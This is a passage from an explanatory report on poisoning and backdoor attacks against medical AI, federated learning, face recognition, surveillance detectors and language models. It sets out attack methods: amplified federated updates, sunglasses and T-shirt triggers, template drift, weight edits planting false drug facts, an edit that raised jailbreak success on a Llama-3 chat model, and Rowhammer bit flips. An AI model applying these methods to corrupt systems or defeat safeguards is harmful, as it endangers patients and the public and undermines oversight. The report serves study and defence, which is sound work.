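| MedCLIP, MIMIC X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% |
| PLIP, bowel tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% |

A customer who knew what to expect would notice the 11-point drop on the MIMIC X-rays. The other changes are small, and the figures for ordinary prompts come from an earlier study, so differences of a point or two mean little.

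This attacker supplies the finished prompt, which is close to tampering with the model. An insider who can only alter images has much less control. When researchers used a fixed patch as the trigger, without tuning it to the model, the attack's success rate ranged from 15% to 100% depending on the model and dataset.

### One malicious hospital among ten

In federated learning, a malicious hospital doesn't have to get past anyone who inspects images, because it sends only changes to the model's weights. A central server combines the changes by averaging:

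new w = w + Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here w is a weight of the shared model, Δ_k is the change that hospital k proposes after training on its own patients, n_k is the number of its training examples and n is the total. If ten hospitals have the same number of examples, each proposed change counts for one tenth.

Suppose nine honest hospitals propose to raise a weight by 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. These add up to 9. The tenth hospital wants the weight to rise by 5. If it proposes 5, the average is (9 + 5) / 10 = 1.4, not far from the honest average of 1.0. But if it guesses roughly what the others will send, it can propose 41, and the average becomes (9 + 41) / 10 = 5. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a general result that no linear combination of updates can withstand even one participant who may send anything, because any update that counts at all can be made large enough to outweigh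 the others.

An ordinary-sized update can also succeed if the attacker repeats it over many rounds. Honest hospitals' data doesn't contain the trigger, so their training may barely change some of the weights that the backdoor needs. If nothing reverses the attacker's changes to those weights, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between their current values and the values the attacker wants. After 20 rounds, the attacker has closed 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the original gap.

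The server can defend against poisoning by limiting the size of each update or by replacing the average with a statistic less sensitive to extremes. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest proposals and averages the rest, while a median takes the middle value. The table applies these rules to the same ten hospitals. In the last column, no hospital is malicious, but the tenth legitimately proposes 5 because it treats only children.

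| Rule | Attacker proposes 5 | Attacker proposes 41 | Children's hospital proposes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Proposals limited to 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three defences stop the enlarged update. (In practice, servers usually limit the length of the whole update, not each weight separately.) The defences also remove most of the children's hospital's contribution, because they depend only on the numbers in each update, and the hospital's numbers are the same as the attacker's. The shared model may then perform worse for children, or for patients with a disease that only one hospital sees often.

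An attacker who knows the rule can also keep malicious updates within the range of the honest ones. Abtahi cites research in which attackers got past robust averaging this way. That range is wider when the hospitals' patients differ more, which gives the attacker more room. The server must also see each hospital's update to find a median, but some federated systems hide individual updates from the server to protect patients' privacy.

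*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting participants by their loss instead, measured on trusted data held by the server. The method needs only one honest participant besides the server, and it beat the median and the trimmed mean on pictures of digits, clothing and everyday objects. It could be fairer to the children's hospital if the trusted data included children. But the attacks in these tests flipped labels, reversed updates or added noise, which tend to make a model worse overall. A backdoored model can have a low loss on trusted data that doesn't contain the trigger, so the method might not detect it.

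### Eight hypothetical attacks

Abtahi's article describes eight ways someone might poison health care AI. These are exercises in threat modelling, or working out what an attacker could do before anyone has done it. In Karolinska Institutet's interview *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi confirms that the scenarios are hypothetical and doesn't suggest that such attacks are happening.

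| System | What the attacker does | Intended result | Estimated time to discovery | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Adds images through PACS | Misses cases in certain groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Falsifies feedback | Favours certain drugs | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Falsifies feedback | Favours certain providers | 3–6 months | Medium |
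| Federated pathology model | Sends poisoned updates from one hospital | Misclassifies rare cancers | Over 1 year | Medium |
| AI scribe | Sends in fake patients | Corrupts models trained on the records | Over 1 year or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Alters past allocation records | Favours certain centres or groups | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage | Alters records from past crises | Gives certain groups lower priority | Over 1 year | Low |
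| Commercial medical model | Poisons it at the vendor | Affects 50–200 institutions | Over 1 year | Medium |

"Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that the scenario is an extrapolation. None of the eight scenarios has the top rating, which requires direct support from studies relevant to health care.

### How long would discovery take?

According to the article's abstract, discovery commonly takes 6 to 12 months, but only two of the eight scenarios have that estimate, and five have longer ones. All the estimates come from expert judgment because there were no incidents to measure.

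A rough calculation shows what the delay depends on. Suppose that a hospital confirms 20 cancers a month and that its model normally finds 90% of them. An attacker makes the model fail in a group of patients who account for 5% of the cancers, or one a month. The hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of confirmed cancers it needs is about

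n = (1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

where p is the normal detection rate and q the rate after the attack. If the model misses every cancer in the group, the overall rate falls only from 90% to 85.5%. The figures for the group alone come from exact probabilities, because the formula is unreliable for so few cases.

| Effect on the targeted group | Hospital checks all patients together | Hospital checks the group separately |
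|---|---|---|
| Model misses every cancer | About 310 cases, 15 months | 2 cases, 2 months |
| Model finds half as many as before | About 1,170 cases, nearly 5 years | 7 cases, 7 months |

Checking by group therefore matters far more than checking for longer. But a hospital that watched 20 groups at this threshold would get about one false alarm each time it checked them all. The months in the table also depend on the hospital learning the true diagnosis soon. If the model and the doctor both miss an early cancer, the hospital may not find out until the patient has symptoms.

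An estimate of 6 to 12 months is therefore reasonable for a hospital that checks by group but too optimistic for one that doesn't. An earlier version of the article, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), similarly predicts that monitoring overall outcomes will eventually reveal severe backdoors, but not subtle ones that resemble existing inequalities in care.

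### Does privacy law protect the attacker?

Abtahi argues that privacy law makes poisoning harder to detect. To find a group of fake patients with similar scripted histories, a hospital has to compare records across many people. The US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict such comparisons. The hospital may therefore need grounds for suspicion before it can run the only analysis that could provide them.

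The article itself weakens this argument by acknowledging that both laws allow processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and by calling the difficulties operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. A hospital that compares its own model's answers with its own patients' later diagnoses is doing ordinary quality control, which is probably the easiest kind of check to justify. The argument is stronger when several hospitals train a model together, because tracing an attack may require one of them to examine another's records. Even then, part of the obstacle is technical, since federated learning is designed to keep those records separate.

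### Comparing different models

Abtahi proposes looking for poisoning by running several models on the same patients. The proposal uses MEDLEY, a framework Abtahi helped design, which shows where the models disagree instead of merging their answers. For a radiology model, the hospital would run the current version alongside the two previous ones and models from other vendors. Staff would first record how often the models normally disagree, then investigate if disagreements rose sharply for one group of patients.

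The article labels all of this unvalidated, and nobody has measured how many alerts the system would produce or what running so many models would cost. Older versions help only if the poison arrived after the hospital installed them, and models from different vendors only if they don't share a poisoned source, such as a public dataset. Khan and colleagues found that a prompt poisoned on MedCLIP kept almost all its effect when they moved it to BioMedCLIP, although the effect weakened considerably in the other direction. Two hospitals that downloaded the same prompt could therefore get the same wrong answer from different models.

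The method would also have trouble detecting an attacker who targets a few individuals. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a month and its models normally disagree on 4% of them. Five triggered scans would raise disagreements from 400 to 405. A doctor who reviewed all 405 might still save those five patients, but Abtahi wants staff to look for patterns instead of investigating individual disagreements, to spare them the extra work.

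### Would a radiologist notice?

In all these scenarios, doctors also read the scans and might catch a poisoned model's errors. Abtahi and colleagues' projections of harm assume that later safeguards will catch some of the errors, but they didn't measure how many. None of the experiments on backdoors in scans tested whether radiologists would catch the false results.

The harm a poisoned model does depends on how the hospital uses it. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and a radiologist working alone finds 80 of them. An unpoisoned model that finds 90% of the other 20 raises the total to 98. If a poisoned model misses all 100 but the radiologist reads every scan before seeing its output, the total falls back to 80, so 18 patients lose the benefit of the model but are no worse off than without it. If the radiologist sees the model's "normal" result first and feels reassured, the total could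 be lower than 80. If the hospital lets the model clear normal scans without a doctor reading them, the total is zero.

Human reading probably works better against false alarms. When the model reports a disease that isn't there, as in Nwadike and colleagues' attack, a radiologist has a definite claim to check. Nwadike and colleagues also produced heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the model. On marked X-rays, the hot area moved from the lungs to the breastbone, where the trigger was, which would give a radiologist who saw it reason to doubt the result. But the researchers didn't study triggers placed where the disease itself might appear, and Feng and colleagues' trigger is spread across the whole image, so a heatmap may not show a suspicious spot.

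## What could poisoning do to face recognition and video surveillance?

Poisoning could make a face recognition system miss a wanted person, or match a stranger's face to an innocent person's name. Researchers have backdoored face recognition models with ordinary triggers such as sunglasses, and have made person detectors ignore anyone wearing a particular T-shirt. A trigger is easier to use in surveillance than in medicine, because people choose what they wear in front of a camera. None of the backdoor experiments below attacked a system that a police force or company was using.

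### How a face becomes a match

In modern face recognition, as *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) explains, a neural network turns a picture of a face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. FaceNet, one of the networks tested in the paper, produces 512 numbers. Developers train the network on pictures of thousands of people, so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists and pictures of different people get dissimilar ones. The trained network also works on faces that were not in the training pictures.

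The operator enrols a person by storing the embeddings of a few pictures of them as a template. A collection of templates is called a gallery. When a new face appears, the software compares the face's embedding with each template and reports a match if the distance between them is below a threshold.

The threshold matters a great deal when a camera compares every passer-by with a long list. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) gives three thresholds for ArcFace, another common network. The last column below is an added calculation that assumes the comparisons are independent.

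| Match if the distance is below | False matches per comparison | Chance that a stranger matches someone on a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.69 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.62 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |

Even at the strictest of these settings, a station with 50,000 passengers a day would get about 500 false alarms a day. An operator can choose a stricter setting, but will then miss more of the people on the list.

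An attacker can poison the pictures that train the network, which affects every gallery that uses it, or the gallery itself, which affects only the people enrolled there. (Editing the finished network's weights to hide one person is tampering, and needs no poisoned data.)

### Sunglasses as a key

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered an insider who can add a few pictures to the training set but knows nothing about the model or the other pictures. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they added five near-copies of one photograph, labelled as somebody else. The model then gave that photograph the false name in all ten trials.

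They also pasted purple sunglasses onto various people's faces and labelled the pictures as one target person. With 57 such pictures in the training set, the model identified about 90% of faces wearing the pasted sunglasses as the target. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.8% for a clean model, and other glasses didn't set off the backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) independently reproduced the attack and reports a 100% success rate.

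The 57 pictures are less than 0.01% of the dataset, but they would make up more than a tenth of a typical target's pictures, because the dataset has fewer than 470 pictures per person on average. To make the sunglasses harder to notice, Chen and colleagues made them 80% transparent in the training pictures and solid only when attacking the trained system, and 57 pictures were still enough for the attack to work. With large black-framed glasses, 57 pictures gave a success rate of only 7%. Fading the glasses doesn't hide the strangers' faces, though, so an inspector who looked at all the pictures under the target's name could still notice the attack.

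Real glasses gave mixed results. Five friends of the researchers were photographed from five angles, wearing a pair of sunglasses and then a pair of reading glasses. For each person, Chen and colleagues poisoned a model with the other four people's photographs and some edited ones, then tested it on the person left out. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for two people to be misidentified from every angle, but 200 were not enough for the other three. With reading glasses, 80 poisoned pictures were enough for each person to be misidentified from at least one angle. One angle may be enough to open a door, since the attacker can turn their head until the lock accepts them. But someone who wants to cross a station without being recognised needs the backdoor to work in almost every frame, so a single angle is of little use.

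### Seven everyday objects

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested real objects more thoroughly. They photographed ten volunteers with and without seven trigger objects, taking 3,205 pictures, and adapted three existing face recognition networks to tell the volunteers apart. A quarter of the training pictures showed the trigger and were labeled with a false name. The table gives the attack success rate for each network, followed by the lowest accuracy on clean pictures among the three. When trained without poisoned pictures, all three networks scored 99% or 100% on clean pictures.

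| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Outline tattoo | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

Earrings worked badly as a trigger because the networks respond mostly to features near the centre of the face. Some of the other triggers also lowered accuracy on clean images by up to ten points, which a customer might notice. Sunglasses caused almost no drop.

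Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker must poison 15% to 25% of the training data, compared with Chen and colleagues' 0.01%. But Wenger's team had only about 430 clean training pictures, so these rates correspond to roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. Chen's team used a similar number of poisoned pictures in a dataset more than a thousand times larger. As with the language models, the number of poisoned examples seems a better guide to an attack's difficulty than their share of the data, although the two teams used different networks and triggers.

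### Networks that never saw the wanted person

The networks in both experiments had a separate output for each person in the training data, so the attacker could train them to identify anyone wearing sunglasses as one particular person. A police watchlist can't work this way unless its owner retrains the network for every new suspect. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that practical systems are commonly open-set, meaning they must handle people who weren't in the training data.

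An open-set network has no output for any particular person, so the attacker has to corrupt the embeddings. The attacker could make the network give nearly the same embedding to everyone who wears a trigger, such as a certain pair of glasses. A wearer would then match any gallery picture that shows the trigger, including one of an accomplice who enrolled wearing the same glasses.

Voth and colleagues found that older attacks perform poorly in this setting. They got a backdoor to work by designing a new loss function, which an insider who only supplies pictures can't change. However, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) examined 20 recognition pipelines and 15 attack scenarios in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, and report that poisoned data alone can backdoor modern embedding networks. It therefore isn't settled how much control over training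 an attacker needs.

### Galleries that update themselves

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some systems automatically add new pictures to a person's template. Lovisotto and colleagues give Apple's Face ID as an example. They studied an attacker who has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the victim's device, but can't alter its files.

1. The attacker designs coloured glasses that move their own embedding close enough to the victim's for the system to accept it.
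2. The system adds the accepted picture to the template, which stretches the range of faces it will accept towards the attacker.
3. The attacker repeats this with glasses that disguise them less.
4. Eventually the system accepts the attacker's bare face. It still accepts the victim, who notices nothing.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. Each template started with ten pictures. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The ranges cover three networks.

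| How the system measures distance | After 1 added picture | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| To the nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

Simple geometry explains the difference. Suppose that the system accepts anything within a distance r, and that each poisoned picture lies right at the edge, in the attacker's direction. If the system uses the nearest picture, each addition moves the edge by a full r. If it uses the average, the first addition moves the edge by r/11, because it is one picture among eleven, and ten additions move it by

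r × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/20) ≈ 0.67r

The attacker knew the network in these tests. When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, the success rate fell to around 15%. The glasses were also digital overlays on photographs, and real ones would be harder to control.

Poisoned additions all pull the template in the same direction, and Lovisotto and colleagues used this to detect more than 99% of attacks within two pictures. At that setting, their check on FaceNet also flagged about 8% of legitimate updates. The rate was about 14% for pictures of users in glasses, which also shift an embedding in a consistent direction.

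The attacker also has to get past any check that the camera is looking at a live face. Without such a check, they could hold up the victim's photograph instead of poisoning anything. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how to poison this check by hiding features of a chosen fake in training pictures of live faces. The model should then accept that fake as live.

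Allowing only staff to change the gallery protects it from the coloured-glasses attack, but an insider could still delete a wanted person's template or file a stranger's photograph under that person's name. This requires no knowledge of machine learning and takes effect at the next search. However, it is easier to investigate than a poisoned network, because an auditor can compare each entry with the original photograph and a log of changes.

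### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Surveillance software usually has to find a person before it can recognise or follow them. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned this step with a blue T-shirt showing a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50. They filmed volunteers in various shirts and drew a box around everyone except the person in the blue one. They added 502 of these pictures, about 3% of the total, to a standard training set. An inspector could easily mistake one missing box for an annotator's error, but hundreds of missing boxes around the same shirt would be suspicious.

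They tested three detectors on videos of people who weren't in the training pictures, in settings including a car park entrance and a crowded basketball court. On average, the detectors missed the wearer in 90% to 100% of frames in every setting, and their accuracy on the standard test was as good as before. The detectors still found people wearing the same shirt in other colours, and wearers who had their backs to the camera, hiding the bear.

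A person may not stay hidden even if a detector misses them in most frames. In the video where the attack worked least well, one detector still found the wearer in 17% of frames, or roughly 60 frames in six seconds. An alarm that needs only one detection would have gone off. The videos also showed people at most 10 metres away, and a camera high on a wall would get a poorer view of the bear.

The attack's success also depends on the detector's design. The poisoned pictures alone largely failed against Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. Ma and colleagues overcame this only by also changing the training procedure, which gave an average success rate of up to 94%.

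*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that a similar attack succeeded 58% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, 78% with 2% and 85% with 5%, but only 90% with half of it poisoned. *TransCAB* (2022) describes a better-hidden attack that uses a T-shirt trigger and annotations that look correct.

Newer attacks can have a wider range of effects. *ODPure* (2026) describes backdoors that make a detector report objects that aren't there, which could wear out guards with false alarms. *DETOUR* (2026) cites an attack called AnywhereDoor, in which one trigger, placed anywhere in the image, can cause several kinds of error. But many of these attacks use triggers edited into the image, and *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier findings that such attacks carry over poorly to real objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes the field as still in its early stages.

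### Following people and spotting unusual events

Person re-identification means finding the same person in footage from several cameras whose views don't overlap. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a re-identification network mistake anyone carrying a certain object for a chosen target. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification* (2022) describes a backdoor with the same effect that is triggered by invisible changes to the image, so the attacker would need access to the video feed. In either case, investigators tracing the target through a city could follow somebody else.

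Video anomaly detectors flag unusual events, such as a fight or a person on a railway track. There seems to be little or no published research on poisoning them. In *Invisibility Cloak*, Karim and Yilmaz (2025) hid events from such detectors using evasion rather than poisoning. *BadSAD* (2024) used poisoning to make abnormal images pass as normal, but only with still images. Poisoning video might be quite easy, because many detectors learn from labels that apply to a whole video, and checking a "normal" label would require watching all of it.

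### Who is harmed by a miss and by a false match?

A system that misses a wanted person fails anyone that person later harms, as well as the public that paid for the cameras. Nobody gets an alert, so the failure may stay hidden until investigators find the person in old footage. Even then, a miss caused by poisoning looks the same as an ordinary error.

An innocent person whom the system matches may face a police stop, an arrest or a refused border crossing. They know that something has gone wrong, but the operator, who could inspect the model, may assume it is another ordinary false alarm because there are so many. An officer who compares the two photographs carefully should catch a false match that depends on sunglasses, since the faces belong to different people, but when the system misses someone, there is no match to review.

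One backdoor can cause both harms. If a burglar's glasses make the system report a named employee, the burglar goes undetected and the police go to the employee. If the trigger is sold in shops, it can also affect people who have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose certain sunglasses make a network report a wanted person, and one passer-by in 10,000 wears a pair. At the station with 50,000 passengers, five people a day would be stopped because of their sunglasses, and these cases would be hard to pick out among the 500 ordinary false alarms.

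### Poisoning as self-defence

Some people poison data to avoid being recognised. Companies have collected photographs from the web to build face-search services, usually without asking the people in them. Fawkes and LowKey are tools that "cloak" a photograph by changing it slightly before its owner posts it. The cloaked photograph looks almost the same to a friend, but its embedding is very different from that of the real face. If a company builds its gallery or trains its model from cloaked photographs, its system should fail to match a later, unaltered picture to that person.

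Cloaking can work well against a given model. In one test, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) cut a network's accuracy on protected people to 8% by altering their training pictures.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this protection won't last. A user can't change an altered photograph once a company has copied it, so that copy must fool every model the company will ever use, including ones trained on the output of the cloaking tool itself. Even without training such a model, the company can keep the photographs and wait for a better network, and the researchers showed that this defeats both Fawkes and LowKey. They therefore reject the idea of an arms race, since a better cloak doesn't protect photographs already collected. Fawkes had been downloaded more than 500,000 times, and they worry that it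 gives its users a false sense of security.

Uncloaked photographs can also undermine cloaking. If a person appears in 40 pictures online and each has an independent 5% chance of being uncloaked, perhaps because a friend posted it, the chance that at least one is uncloaked is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A service that identifies a face by finding the nearest stored picture may need only one uncloaked picture to recognize the person.

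Cloaking can still help in the short term. A protester who fears identification this month benefits from a tool that works for a year, and some services may be slow to replace their networks. *Data Leverage* (2020) adds that when a company detects poisoned data and deletes it, the effect is the same as if the users had withheld it. That helps someone who wants to stay out of a gallery, but a company that can wait has no reason to delete anything. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues have the stronger case about the long term. It is reasonable to cloak a photograph that one would post anyway, but the availability of cloaking is a poor reason to post a photograph one would otherwise keep private.

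### What outsiders can't test

Researchers don't know what data most commercial and police systems were trained on, which thresholds they use, or whether their galleries update automatically. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that this secrecy also hinders attackers, and calls poisoning the training data "far from feasible" because they usually don't know the system. That is a fair point about outsiders, but it doesn't apply to an insider like the one Chen and colleagues imagined, who doesn't need to know anything about the model.

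Secrecy also helps less if a vendor trains on public data such as FaceScrub, a collection of named faces. Carlini and colleagues found that some of the domains hosting its images had expired and were for sale. A buyer could leave the names unchanged and make the address of one person's picture return a photograph of somebody else in sunglasses. The attack would work only if the buyer controlled enough addresses under a single name and the vendor skipped the hash check. Outsiders can't tell whether any vendor trains this way unless the vendor discloses it, voluntarily or under biometric rules.

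## What if the finished model is altered instead of its data?

An attacker who can change a finished model doesn't have to poison any data. They can test the altered model before anyone uses it, and only further training by the user would dilute the change. But they need access to the file that stores the weights, the channel that delivers updates, or the machine that runs the model. Researchers with such access have hidden chosen people from a face recognition network, planted false drug facts in language models, and created a backdoor by changing a single bit.

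### Hiding one face

Most backdoors in face recognition need a trigger such as sunglasses, which a border officer can ask a traveller to take off. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir edited a network so that it fails on a person's ordinary face.

Their method relies on the geometry of embeddings. FaceNet's 512 numbers describe an arrow in 512-dimensional space, and the system in effect compares two faces by the angle between their arrows. The arrows for one person form a narrow cone, and the cones of different people are almost at right angles to each other.

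In a simplified example with three dimensions, the target's cone surrounds the north pole. Two pictures of the target might have the embeddings (0.1, 0, 0.99) and (−0.1, 0, 0.99), which are about 12° apart. If the attacker makes the network set the third number to zero, the embeddings become (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0), which point in opposite directions, so the system treats them as two different people. With 512 dimensions, an average embedding loses only 1/512 of its squared length, and the angles between other people's pictures hardly change.

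To make the system confuse two people, the attacker removes the direction that runs from one cone to the other. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both become (0.5, 0.5, 0). The merged cone is wider than the originals, so Zehavi and colleagues also stretch the space slightly to narrow the cone.

Either edit only requires multiplying the network's last weight matrix by another matrix. The attacker needs some pictures of the targets, but no training and no pictures of anyone else.

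When Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities one at a time, the network classified two pictures of the hidden celebrity as different people 97.0% to 98.3% of the time. Its accuracy on other people, originally 99.35%, fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. With all ten hidden in one network, accuracy was still 98.87%. In another test, the edited network matched pictures of Morgan Freeman with pictures of Scarlett Johansson 98.5% of the time. The table gives average success rates for randomly chosen people.

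| Network's training data | Test set | Hiding a person | Merging two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Standard | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Standard | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Look-alikes | 99.5% | 77.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Look-alikes | 99.5% | 67.5% |

The look-alike test set requires a stricter threshold for a match. This makes merging two people harder but hiding one slightly easier.

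These rates are per pair of pictures. If a hidden person passes ten cameras and each comparison has an independent 2.3% chance of a match, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. A police force with two photographs of each wanted person could also find a hidden person by checking whether the network still matches their two photographs. Merged faces are harder to find this way, because the second person may not be in the gallery.

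Zehavi and colleagues imagine an attacker who downloads a public network, edits it and publishes the result as a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning often changes only the last layers, so a change there looks ordinary. However, the edit reduces the number of directions in which the last matrix's outputs can vary from 512 to 511. The researchers describe how to check for this reduction and how an attacker could disguise it.

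Someone who has the original network can also subtract its last matrix from that of the suspicious network. The method's algebra implies that hiding a person changes the matrix in only one direction and merging two people changes it in at most two, even with the disguise. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes it in many directions. An attacker could obscure this difference by also doing some real fine-tuning.

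### Changing one medical fact

In 2024, Han and colleagues (not the team that poisoned lane detectors) made a similar edit to language models. Their method treats certain layers as stores of associations. One weight matrix turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a key. A second matrix, W, turns the key into another list, called a value, which influences the words that follow.

Let k be the key for insulin. The value Wk leads the model to write that insulin treats hyperglycaemia, or high blood sugar. The attacker first searches for a value v* that leads to "hypoglycaemia" instead, which means low blood sugar and is a condition that insulin makes worse. In simplified form, the new matrix is

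W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v*, so the model now associates insulin with the wrong condition. For any key at right angles to k, the added term contributes nothing and the output stays the same. The full formula also accounts for how the numbers in the keys vary together.

The attack alters about 1.1% of the model's weights, all in one layer. In a model with 6 billion parameters, that is about 66 million weights, so the attacker has to rewrite a substantial part of the file to change one fact.

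Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 biomedical statements, which they wrote with the help of GPT-4o. A doctor checked 50 of them and found 47 consistent with the intended false claim. After the edits, the average probability of the true completion fell and that of the false one rose greatly, including when they paraphrased the prompt. A model given a false fact about nitroprusside, a blood pressure drug, described it as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts.

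The models' perplexity on general text didn't change, but this is a weak test, because one false fact could hardly affect an average over ordinary text. A comparison with fine-tuning on the false statements is more informative, because it included prompts unrelated to the planted fact. Direct editing changed the models' responses to those prompts less than fine-tuning did, and it also had more effect on their answers to related questions.

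The researchers also planted false statements in Llama-3 8B that were linked to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model gave a different answer from the original 36.0% of the time, so most answers stayed the same, and a changed answer isn't always wrong. Similarly, planted claims in Tian and Rizoiu's game with capital cities affected the models' choices less than their direct answers.

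The same method can change a model's behavior as well as its facts. Han and colleagues used it to link sensitive topics such as crime to replies that open by agreeing to help. This raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from a Llama-3 chat model from 2% to 58%.

Hospitals may choose openly published models because they can run them without sending patients' data to another company. An attacker could insert an edited version when a research group downloads a model, fine-tunes it or publishes the result. Comparing a file's hash with the official copy's reveals any change, but legitimate fine-tuning changes the hash too. Han and colleagues therefore propose permanently recording every update and running automated medical tests before anyone accepts it. They haven't tried this on a large scale, and all the models they edited had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

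### Flipping a single bit

A computer copies a model's weights into memory to run it, and an attacker may be able to change them there without touching the model file. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row repeatedly, some cells in the rows beside it may lose enough charge to change from 1 to 0 or the reverse before the chip next refreshes them. This effect, called Rowhammer, can let one program alter another program's data.

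The damage depends on which bit changes. Many models store each weight as 32 bits, which represent a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A weight of 0.75 has an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.5. The table shows how four different bit flips would change the weight.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| A high bit of the fraction | 0.875 |
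| The sign | −0.75 |
| The lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| The highest bit of the exponent | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

The last of these would wreck the model, and the first is usually too small to matter. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) look for flips with effects between these two. From the last layer, they choose a positive weight below 1 whose exponent is a single flip away from 127, so that the flip raises the weight to between 1 and 2. Then they calculate a trigger that makes the neuron feeding that weight respond strongly. In their illustration, the neuron's output is 0.1 for an ordinary image and 10 for an image with the trigger.

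| Image | Contribution to the attacker's class before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 |
| With trigger | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 |

The flip therefore hardly affects ordinary images but gives the attacker's class a large advantage when the trigger is present. Across four image datasets, including one of traffic signs, the attack had an average success rate of 99.6% and reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.06%. Earlier attacks of this kind needed roughly ten to a hundred flips or more and worked only on quantised models, which store weights as small integers to save memory and are common on phones and other small devices. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit attack on quantised models too.

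Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the model's weights, a few ordinary images and a program running on the same machine as the model. The trigger depends on the altered weight, so the attacker has less choice than in BadNets, where any mark could be the trigger. Somebody still has to get the trigger into the camera's picture.

Getting the right bit to flip is also difficult, because only some memory cells are weak enough. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that these cells differ so much between chips that a backdoor designed for one device may fail entirely on another.

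In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) designed each backdoor around the weak memory cells of one machine. They attacked a desktop Intel chip whose main processor and graphics processor share memory, as they do in many embedded computers. Their program paused the model's software twice, first to move the chosen weights onto weak cells and then to flip the bits. Across three networks, each in two number formats, the attack success rate averaged 88.9% and accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%.

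This attacker has to test the machine's memory beforehand, read the model file, and pause somebody else's program at the right moment. On an ordinary Linux system, a program without special privileges can pause only programs that belong to the same user. Someone with that much access could often find an easier way to change the model.

### Does error-correcting memory stop these attacks?

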